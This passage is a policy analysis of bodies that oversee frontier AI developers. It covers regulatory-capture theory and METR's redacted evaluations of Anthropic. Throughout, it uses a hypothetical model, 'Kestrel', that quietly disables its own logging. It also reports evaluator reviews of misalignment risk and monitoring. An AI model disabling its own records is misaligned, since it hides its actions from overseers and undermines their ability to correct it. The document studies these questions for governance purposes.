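The US institute also dates from November 2023. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards. On 3 June 2025, the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that, "under the direction of President Trump", the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 the administration renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

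The centre's remit changed when it was first renamed and stayed mostly the same after the second renaming. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government". The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems for hidden weaknesses and represents the United States abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

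That list does not include alignment. The centre could probably study Kestrel's logging fault if someone argued that it threatened national security, but a model that quietly disables its own records does not clearly fall within a remit focused on weapons and hacking. The centre's duty to resist foreign regulation is also hard to reconcile with its membership of an international network. A joint finding against an American model could give another country grounds to restrict that model, and the centre's remit might then require it to oppose the restriction.

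The centre is also small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

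Control of the centre has meanwhile moved toward the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, whom the commerce secretary had invited to co-manage the centre six months earlier. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the administration had asked the centre to report informally to a White House office.

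Critics quoted in that story feared that the White House might soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre attention and money. No one has publicly shown that a finding was altered, but the centre publishes nothing that outsiders could use for comparison.

The centre's rules are also hard to see. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The administration has reportedly stopped some models from being released, but the centre's published remit does not give the centre that power, which lies elsewhere in the government, whatever its legal basis.

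### Did the companies ask for this?

Both renamings were government decisions. The companies whose position is public wanted the centre to be better funded and more secure than it was. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie attributed the survival of the institute's core mission in 2025 partly to support from industry groups. ABC News reported that OpenAI asked policymakers in 2026 to give the centre more money and backing.

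In March 2025, OpenAI suggested to the White House that AI companies be able to deal with federal agencies through a single office, perhaps a reworked safety institute. Less than three months later, the Commerce Department made the institute industry's primary point of contact. At least one company therefore wanted such a change, but the timing does not prove that its suggestion caused it. An administration that had promised to cut regulation might well have given the institute the same remit anyway.

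Political control therefore describes what happened to the American centre in 2026 better than corporate capture does. The danger for oversight is similar, because a company that wants a lenient result may now need to persuade a few people in the White House instead of a technical staff.

### The US consortium of companies and researchers

In November 2023 NIST also founded a much larger body, the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC). It started work in early 2024 with about 200 organisations and grew to more than 280, including companies, universities and civil society groups. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, names Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the members. Organisations, including those outside the United States, may apply to join, but individuals may not. Members sign a research agreement with NIST and contribute expertise, data, products or models.

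NIST chooses the consortium's members, organises the work and controls what they may say about it, so authority is not shared in the way the word "consortium" suggests. The consortium can't require a company to take part, and it doesn't judge the companies that do. NIST allows members to make a statement about their participation, but they must add that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium".

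In May 2026 NIST renamed its consortium the NIST AI Consortium and rewrote its purpose. NIST's 2023 *Federal Register Notice* gave the purpose as finding techniques and metrics that "promote development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". The new version says "promote the development and use of AI". It drops "responsible" and "safe and trustworthy" but keeps most of the rest of the sentence.

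FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* traces the change to a recommendation in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Again, the public evidence suggests that the change came from the government. Companies may well have welcomed the new wording, but there is no sign that they wrote it.

Six task groups now do the work. One NIST group is drafting standards for testing AI systems, which will then go into a standards process led by the private sector. Others work on evaluation methods, templates for documenting models, ways of labelling risks, and the weaknesses of language models used in intelligence analysis. NIST also restarted a group on chemical and biological security. The standards group probably offers companies the most influence, since a definition that enters a draft early can last for years.

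Outsiders have little chance of seeing whether that happens. FedScoop found that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* says members may describe their participation only in the approved wording. Members must also send NIST drafts of opinion pieces for clearance before publishing them. These rules sensibly stop companies from advertising membership as a seal of approval, but they could also stop a member university from reporting that companies had weakened a draft.

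### A UN panel and a research fund

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Employees of AI companies may serve, and all members must disclose conflicts of interest.

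The panel is a small version of the scientific commission that Ho and colleagues outlined in 2023. Each year it assesses existing research in a report that may inform policy but not prescribe it, and its mandate excludes military AI. It cannot test a model or demand a company's records, so if a developer withholds evidence of misalignment, the panel cannot find it, however independent its members are.

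The Alignment Project funds new research. AISI launched it in July 2025 with £15 million and partners that included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the new total of about £27 million. The project gives outside researchers grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon supplies computing power.

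Of these bodies, the Alignment Project focuses most directly on alignment and has the least to do with oversight. It sets no standards for companies and has no part in release decisions. Because it doesn't judge companies, their money can't buy leniency, but it could still influence which questions researchers study. The main protection against that influence is that AISI, a government body, runs the fund. This protection would weaken if companies came to supply most of the budget.

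### The Frontier Model Forum

Member companies run the Frontier Model Forum. Four companies founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. The six firms fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*.

When the Forum began, it promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", according to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. Its current governance summary mentions only the executive director and the operating board. The companies would have held the votes even with an active advisory board.

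Membership depends on how the Forum defines a frontier model. The 2023 definition required a model to exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, which, read literally, only the leading model could do. The present definition is looser and requires a model to outperform all other models that have been in wide use for at least twelve months.

A developer several months behind the leaders can meet the Forum's capability requirement. Based on AISI's estimate of the gap in cybersecurity, the makers of the best Chinese open-weight models could plausibly meet it, though none belongs to the Forum.

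Besides capability, the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires firms to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for managing them, and support outside evaluations. Firms must also show that their internal safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and promise at least three years of financial support. Some AI companies would fail these conditions, but they apply to the company's own procedures and give the Forum no power to stop a release.

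In October 2023 the Forum announced a fund for safety research, with more than $10 million in initial commitments from its backers and partners (Reuters, 2023). By June 2026 it had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations, the Forum's executive director said in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026). That is about one year's budget for the American government centre, spread over nearly three years. Although useful to academics, the sum is very small for companies of this size.

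The Frontier Model Forum's most distinctive achievement is an information-sharing agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. Rivals are usually wary of sharing technical information, partly because competition law limits what they may coordinate. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members may share: flaws such as jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

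By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and details of safety measures, according to its *Progress Update*. If one company discovers a trick that makes its model explain how to build a weapon, five competitors can check their own models for the same weakness before the trick spreads. A government institute could not easily replace this exchange, because the companies usually see such attacks first.

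Sharing is voluntary, though, so the maker of Kestrel could decide that a logging fault is an ordinary bug and tell nobody. The channel was also open only to members at first. The Forum's founding mandate included sharing information with governments, but its next planned step was a trial with other frontier companies, and it would add further channels for governments only "as needed".

The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole told Congress that he would not advocate specific policies. He still advised policymakers to strengthen existing voluntary channels, which he said would be "faster and more effective than standing up new institutions from scratch". He is probably right about speed, but the Forum runs one of those channels and could be expected to favor them. A legislator who followed his advice would leave companies in charge of what they disclose.

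The Forum has not published any sanctions for a member that releases an unsafe model or withholds a warning. The harshest penalty would presumably be expulsion, and an expelled company could still sell its models. The Forum resembles a corporate oversight body in that companies founded, fund and govern it, but it has done very little oversight so far. Three of its members plan a Standards Authority that would go further.

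### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 as a non-profit to bring companies together with academics and civil society. Its board includes people from outside the industry, and most of its partner organisations are not companies. Company contributions and charitable grants fund its work, which is mainly research, discussions and voluntary guidance.

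In October 2020 the digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI. It wrote in its letter that it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. It also saw civil society's role in the organisation shrinking. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and similar technologies that enable mass surveillance, a position the Partnership had not taken.

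Most of the Partnership's members were not companies, but it made no binding decisions, so the companies could ignore the other partners' arguments. Access Now's departure does not prove that the rest of the roughly one hundred partners were wasting their time. Access Now had a campaign to run, and a forum that works by consensus could hardly have adopted its demand without losing the companies that build the technology.

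### Powers compared

Under political theorists' test for accountability, as summarised in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), others must be able to observe what a company does, and a competent body must be able to make the company explain itself and impose consequences. The existing joint bodies meet only part of the first condition, and only with the companies' permission. Rost treats companies' voluntary commitments as the arrangement that actually governs the most capable AI systems, and the last column below strongly supports this view.

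| Body | Sets a standard | Gains access | Tests | Publishes | Imposes a consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute network | Guidance for evaluators | Only through its members | Joint exercises up to 2025 | Guidance and methods | No |
| UK institute (AISI) | Advice only | If the company agrees | Yes | Some results | No |
| US centre (CAISSI) | Voluntary guidelines | If the company agrees | Yes, mainly for national security | Stopped in 2026 | No |
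| NIST AI Consortium | Drafts for industry standards | What members contribute | Develops methods, does not judge products | Through NIST | No |
| UN scientific panel | No | No | No | Yearly report | No |
| Alignment Project | No | No | Funds research | Through its researchers | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Voluntary good practice | What members choose to share | Funds some evaluations | General guidance; warnings stay private | No published sanction |
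| Partnership on AI | Voluntary guidance | No | No | Reports and guidance | No |

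## How does a company gain control of the body that oversees it?

A company has little reason to control an overseer that cannot hurt its business. None of the existing joint bodies can delay a release, so few companies would put much effort into capturing them. That would change if a joint body gained real powers. Economists and political scientists have studied what tends to happen when overseers have such powers, mostly in national regulators of industries such as trucking, airlines and banking. Their theories only partly apply to an international AI body.

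### Why a few firms can outorganise the public

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Many economists had assumed that governments regulate an industry to protect the public. Stigler's argument became known as capture theory, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article.

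In Stigler's explanation, an industry gets its way because it has enough at stake to act and individual voters don't. By his figures, quotas on oil imports cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. Spread over about 205 million people, that was roughly $25 each. Hardly anyone would study oil policy or change their vote for $25, but the refiners had good reason to hire lobbyists and fund campaigns. Voters also choose a representative on many issues at once. A politician who opposed oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards couldn't stay in office on the mild support of voters who dislike them, and each industry that lost a favour would work hard to elect someone more helpful.

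An industry gets less of the regulation it wants when another organised group opposes it. In the early 1930s, American railways wanted strict limits on the weight of trucks, which were taking their short-distance business. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the train. Stigler compared the states and found looser limits where farms had more trucks, rail journeys were longer and roads were better. Those factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. His other test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weaker results, which he called "not robust".

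In 1976 Sam Peltzman amended the theory to explain why industries rarely get everything they want. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) lists his paper among the major extensions of Stigler's model. In his model, the regulator wants as much political support as possible and can win it from producers by raising their profits or from consumers by lowering prices. Raising the price to the industry's ideal would lose more support from consumers than it gained from producers, so the regulated price tends to settle between the competitive price and the monopoly price.

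In the hypothetical Kestrel case, if a joint body has to set a permitted rate of logging failures, Stigler's theory suggests that it will choose roughly the rate the developer wants. Peltzman's theory suggests that it will choose a compromise, tighten the limit after a well-publicised accident, and perhaps loosen it again once people stop paying attention.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid innovation, a gap in knowledge between industry and regulators, and concentrated resources make capture more likely in AI. But developers would also face organised opponents. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens established groups in education, healthcare, law and the media, which could try to influence a central regulator. Large customers such as banks might also press for strict testing, since a misaligned agent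 could cause them large losses.

### The price of a supervisor's silence

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) describes a legislature that relies on an agency to find out what a regulated firm is doing. The agency therefore often knows things that the legislature does not, and it may withhold a finding if the firm can reward it enough for its silence.

A simplified model shows how much a supervisor must gain from reporting honestly. Let ΔR be the amount the firm gains if the supervisor hides a finding. The firm cannot easily pass this money to the supervisor. Bribes are illegal, and indirect favours such as a future job usually cost the firm more than they are worth to the supervisor. Suppose the firm must spend 1+λ dollars to give the supervisor one dollar's worth of benefit, where λ is the waste.

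A benefit worth b then costs the firm (1+λ)b. The firm will pay only if this is no more than ΔR, so the largest benefit it can afford to offer is ΔR/(1+λ). Let s be what honest reporting is worth to the supervisor, counting pay, reputation, conscience and the avoided risk of punishment. The firm cannot buy silence if

s ≥ ΔR/(1+λ).

Suppose an honest report on Kestrel would delay its release and cost the company $200 million, and that 1+λ is 4. The threshold is $200 million divided by 4, or $50 million. If the supervisor gains only $10 million from reporting honestly, the company can offer favours worth $11 million to them, at a cost of $44 million, and still save $156 million.

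No government will pay a tester $50 million, five times the American centre's yearly budget, for an honest report. Policies therefore have to lower that threshold as well as increase the reward for honesty.

| Policy | ΔR | 1+λ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | 4 | $50 million |
| A quicker repair process halves the cost of the delay | $100 million | 4 | $25 million |
| A second tester has a 60% chance of finding the fault anyway | $80 million | 4 | $20 million |
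| Limits on gifts and later jobs make favours harder to deliver | $200 million | 10 | $20 million |
| Quicker repairs and limits on favours together | $100 million | 10 | $10 million |

Secure jobs, rewards for accurate findings and penalties for hiding them would all raise s. Changing who chooses and pays the inspector can also raise s. Researchers made this change in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

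Giving the overseer stronger powers can make the problem worse. If the body could ban Kestrel permanently, ΔR might rise from $200 million to several billion, and the threshold would rise with it. Laffont and Tirole concluded that the way to guard against capture is to reduce what interest groups have at stake in regulation. For an AI body, that might mean adding options between approval and a ban, such as limited release while the company repairs a fault. But milder consequences also give companies less reason to build safe models.

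In the summary of a working version, *The politics of government decision-making*, Laffont and Tirole also rejected Stigler's idea that the group willing to pay most captures the regulator. They found that a group has more power when it gains from inefficient regulation, and they measured inefficiency by how much more the industry knows than the legislature. This favours the developer, because a tester can do what the developer wants by staying silent, whereas a campaign group needs the tester to find something and publish it.

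The condition assumes that the supervisor has already found the fault. A company that restricts model access enough to keep the tester from finding it doesn't need to offer any favours. In AI, this may often be the easier way to avoid a bad report.

### Capture without a bargain

Officials can also favour an industry because they have come to share the views of people who work in it. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) used the term cultural capture for influence through shared but unstated assumptions. His main case was American financial regulation in the two decades before the crisis of 2007 to 2009, when agencies generally adopted positions that banks favoured. People often moved between jobs at the agencies and the banks, but Kwak thought it plausible that many officials sincerely believed free financial markets were good for the public, and he wanted to know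 why they found that belief so convincing.

Part of his answer is that people trust those they regard as members of their own group. In one experiment, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than they trusted others, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. People also defer to those with higher status, even when the status is meaningless. Players whom researchers had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game. Finally, people care what those they meet often think of them, which makes it harder to make decisions that hurt those people.

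Kwak found signs of all this in finance. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. At a meeting in 2010, a bank executive mistook an official from one of the bank's existing regulators for a member of the new consumer protection agency. The official replied, "No, I'm one of you." Early in 2011, the head of the agency that regulates derivatives markets estimated that more than 90% of its 475 recent meetings had been with larger institutions or corporations.

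None of this proves that group loyalty or status changed a particular rule. The experiments mostly involved small sums and artificial games, and regulators have many reasons for what they believe. Kwak accepted that it would usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture determined an outcome, but he still considered it a mistake to guard only against bribery and similar practices.

He expected such influence to matter most when an issue is complex and the evidence uncertain, as in alignment evaluations. Suppose Kestrel's engineers say its logging failures are ordinary software bugs. A tester who studied with them and admires their work may accept the explanation too readily, even without any thought of a later job. Paying this tester more would not help, because the tester already believes the report is honest.

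Some agencies seem to resist capture. Kwak contrasted the bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff often join because they want to protect the environment. An AI institute that recruits people worried about AI risk might resist capture for a similar reason, at least until those people start leaving to work for the companies it oversees.

### What would prove capture?

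Because influence can take so many forms, it is easy to see capture everywhere. Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose it too often, and they propose a demanding test. Someone who claims that an industry has captured a regulator should:

1. Give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
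3. Show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The third requirement is usually the hardest to meet. Stigler recommended inferring a regulation's real purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss objected that almost every policy benefits somebody. A company may gain from a rule that also serves the public, or from an honest mistake.

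Motive is not enough to prove capture either. In 1892 a corporate lawyer, Richard Olney, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created a federal railway regulator. He predicted that the regulator would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". His letter is evidence only of what one interested observer expected, though scholars have often quoted it as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the case closest to their standard. The board had allowed no new trunk airlines between its creation in 1938 and Stigler's article, but even in this case they found no conclusive proof that the airlines' own actions had caused the policy.

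The American AI centre became industry's main contact in government soon after OpenAI had suggested something similar. Even if the suggestion caused the decision, the case would not pass the test, because a single point of contact may be good for the public. On the public evidence, this was influence at most.

Agreement between a tester and a company is even weaker evidence of capture. If both conclude that Kestrel is safe, it may simply be safe. A convincing case for capture would need a series of decisions, results from other evaluators for comparison, and records of what the company asked for. If the body publishes none of these, capture is very hard to prove and equally hard to rule out.

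Carpenter and Moss acknowledged that their standard might miss some real cases. Scholars can reasonably accept that, but governments often have to act on incomplete evidence. With AI, proof might come only after a serious accident, so it makes sense to require safeguards against capture well before anyone can show that it has occurred.

They also distinguished weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished or completely replaced the regulation. If companies persuaded a consortium to tolerate 3 logging failures in 1,000 runs instead of 1, but the consortium still stopped models that failed 50 times in 1,000 runs, it would probably be weakly captured and well worth keeping.

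### Evidence from AI policy

Stigler expected industries to use regulation to keep out new competitors. Carpenter and Moss described an opposite form, corrosive capture, in which companies get rules or enforcement weakened. The available research suggests that corrosive capture is the greater worry in AI.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts from government, universities and civil society. They asked which channels of industry influence mattered. Most of the experts were in the United States, and none then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

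| Channel | What companies do | Interviews naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings, host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence research through money and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select what officials learn | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from technical and social prestige | 7 |
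| Media capture | Influence coverage, for example through sponsored content | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Support politicians or offer them benefits | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay or disrupt the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Send officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly worried that corporate influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and one of them thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* likewise argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for protection from competitors in recent decades.

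The interviews give Kwak's theory mixed support. Seven experts mentioned status, and one described politicians who wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". But nobody suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry the way Kwak described in finance. There were few AI regulators to ask about in early 2024, so this may have changed since.

No interviewee thought that companies were then trying to capture their overseers by changing the structure of oversight. By late 2026, three leading developers were planning their own standards authority. The interviews recorded what experts had noticed at an early stage, so they are a poor guide to what companies would try once stricter oversight became likely.

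The counts have other limits. Wei and colleagues chose people partly for convenience. They also showed them a table of possible channels before asking which were relevant, and this may have prompted some answers. A channel that 15 people mention is not necessarily more powerful than one that 4 mention. The researchers also warned that capture of international institutions might look very different.

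For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 news articles published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common types were attempts to shape the debate and "elusion of law", their term for violations or contentious interpretations of laws on subjects such as privacy and copyright. The most frequent arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires lighter regulation.

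Birhane and colleagues want policymakers to treat the situation as an emergency, but their data don't establish that it is one. Each instance in their data is a press report that fits a pattern, and a company can break copyright law without gaining control of a regulator. To meet Carpenter and Moss's test, Birhane and colleagues would also need to show which decisions changed and why.

Both studies rank framing the debate at or near the top of the ways companies gain influence, ahead of money. One explanation is that companies get most of their influence by persuading people. Another is that persuasion takes place in public, so journalists and experts can see it more easily than they can see favours.

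### When many states share an overseer

An oversight body with many member states gives companies more places to apply pressure. They can try to influence its staff, any of its member governments, or the choice of which national institute examines their models.

Choosing the most lenient authority is called forum shopping. Carpenter and Moss describe how American banks did something similar within one country by picking the legal form or market with the least rigorous regulator. Some regulators encouraged this. According to Kwak, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which collected fees from the institutions it supervised, seemed to attract them with the promise of lax regulation. It let one lender, IndyMac, backdate a capital injection to look healthier than it was.

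AI companies would have the same opportunity if a certificate from one country were valid in all the others. Suppose five national institutes all find Kestrel's logging fault, and honest reporting is worth $5 million, $10 million, $10 million, $15 million and $20 million to them. The company still stands to lose $200 million, and it still has to spend four dollars to give an institute one dollar of benefit.

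If any institute can stop the release, the company must persuade all five not to. That takes benefits worth $60 million, which would cost the company $240 million, more than the delay would. If a single certificate is enough, the company needs to persuade only the first institute, at a cost of about $20 million. Adding institutes would make the veto system safer but the single-certificate system more dangerous, since each new institute might be the cheapest to persuade.

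Companies can also gain influence through national delegations. A small country without its own experts might borrow one from a developer, much as some states have included company staff in their delegations to the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping. If the body decides by consensus, one such delegation can block a rule.

A government may defend its own companies unprompted, because it wants the jobs, the tax revenue or a military advantage. The American centre's remit already includes this kind of defence, and companies can encourage it. Some of the European experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said lobbyists appealed to national interests to get better terms for local AI firms. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the French developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would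 have exempted the company.

Carpenter and Moss's test is harder to apply to an international body, because its members represent different publics. A French minister who weakens a rule to protect Mistral may sincerely be serving French voters, while people in the other member states bear part of the risk. If Mistral never asked for help, the case fails the third requirement and is not capture, even though the rule is just as weak. A fair assessment of a joint body would therefore judge its decisions against the interests of everyone they affect, and would examine what companies asked of their own governments as well as of the body.

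Rivalry between states can protect the public, since American and Chinese delegates would each have strong reason to expose lenient treatment of the other country's developers. This protection is weaker when developers in different countries want the same thing. The Warwick Commission's *Regulatory Capture*, on the financial crisis, observes that big banks wanted a level playing field so that they could grow at home and internationally. Large AI companies might likewise prefer one undemanding standard everywhere and ask each government to support it, in which case no delegation would have much reason to object.

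## How far do today's AI evaluators depend on the companies they test?

Evaluators of frontier models depend on the companies that build them for access and often for permission to publish their findings, but much less for money. The best-documented case is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and reviews companies' claims about the models' risks.

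### What METR saw at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). To find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, they held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

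METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It relied mainly on an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

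In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers cannot check much of the assessment. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR was still free to state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

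Anthropic's reason is plausible, and withholding the information may even serve the public, since a description of how to do AI research faster would help every competing company. But a company that wanted to hide embarrassing evidence could give the same reason, and readers have no way to tell the difference.

The missing evidence matters more because the field is young. METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it into an overall judgement. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an auditor could simply verify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Experts with the same evidence could therefore reach different conclusions, and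 in this case only METR and Anthropic have all of it.

### Criticism from the inside

METR used its access to criticise Anthropic. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less certain. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

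METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. People who had only the public report could not have noticed how the two versions differed.

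In an earlier, harsher review, METR (2026) wrote in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions.

In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

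Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or cut any part of it, but did neither. While the company was checking the review, METR made minor changes to wording and method but changed none of its conclusions.

### The more METR sees, the less it can show

METR's terms have improved over time. When it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI redacted details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. METR's Lucas Sato wrote that none of the redactions had affected the conclusions. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot. The companies had no right to approve the resulting public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls this a "meaningful improvement" but adds that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

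| METR's work | What it saw | What companies could stop | What they removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | Internal models and non-public records | Disclosure of non-public evidence | Whatever evidence they did not approve |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Any passage or the whole review | Nothing |
| Research speed assessment, November 2026 | Interviews and internal data over eleven weeks | Disclosure of non-public information | Most of the key evidence |

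In the two autumn cases, Anthropic cut nothing from a review based on a single document and a great deal from an assessment based on deep access. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but evaluators with deeper access see more trade secrets, which gives companies more reason to cut what they write. Greater access may therefore improve an evaluator's judgement while making it harder for others to check.

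Letting companies veto whole reviews is worse than letting them redact parts, because a veto can distort the public record even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and companies block two of the critical ones. The public sees eight reviews, 75% of them favourable, when the true share is 60%. If evaluators may announce that a company blocked a review, readers can at least allow for the missing reviews.

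In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to its internal tools. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But it cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

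Some of the conflict between access and secrecy may have a technical solution. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which the auditing non-profit AVERI tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google never saw. Both sides approved the code in advance. The encrypted questions and the model's weights were then loaded into a sealed computing environment at Google, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. This kept the weights hidden from AVERI and prevented Google from preparing the model for the questions. But AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence, and neither published a safety score, so the trial left the public no better informed.

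### Terms for government institutes

Government institutes also test models by agreement with companies. The American institute signed its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. NIST announced that the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, study risks and remedies with the companies, and suggest safety improvements in cooperation with its British counterpart. The announcement summarised the agreements but did not include their text. It also left out how long testers would have before a release and whether a company could object to what they published.

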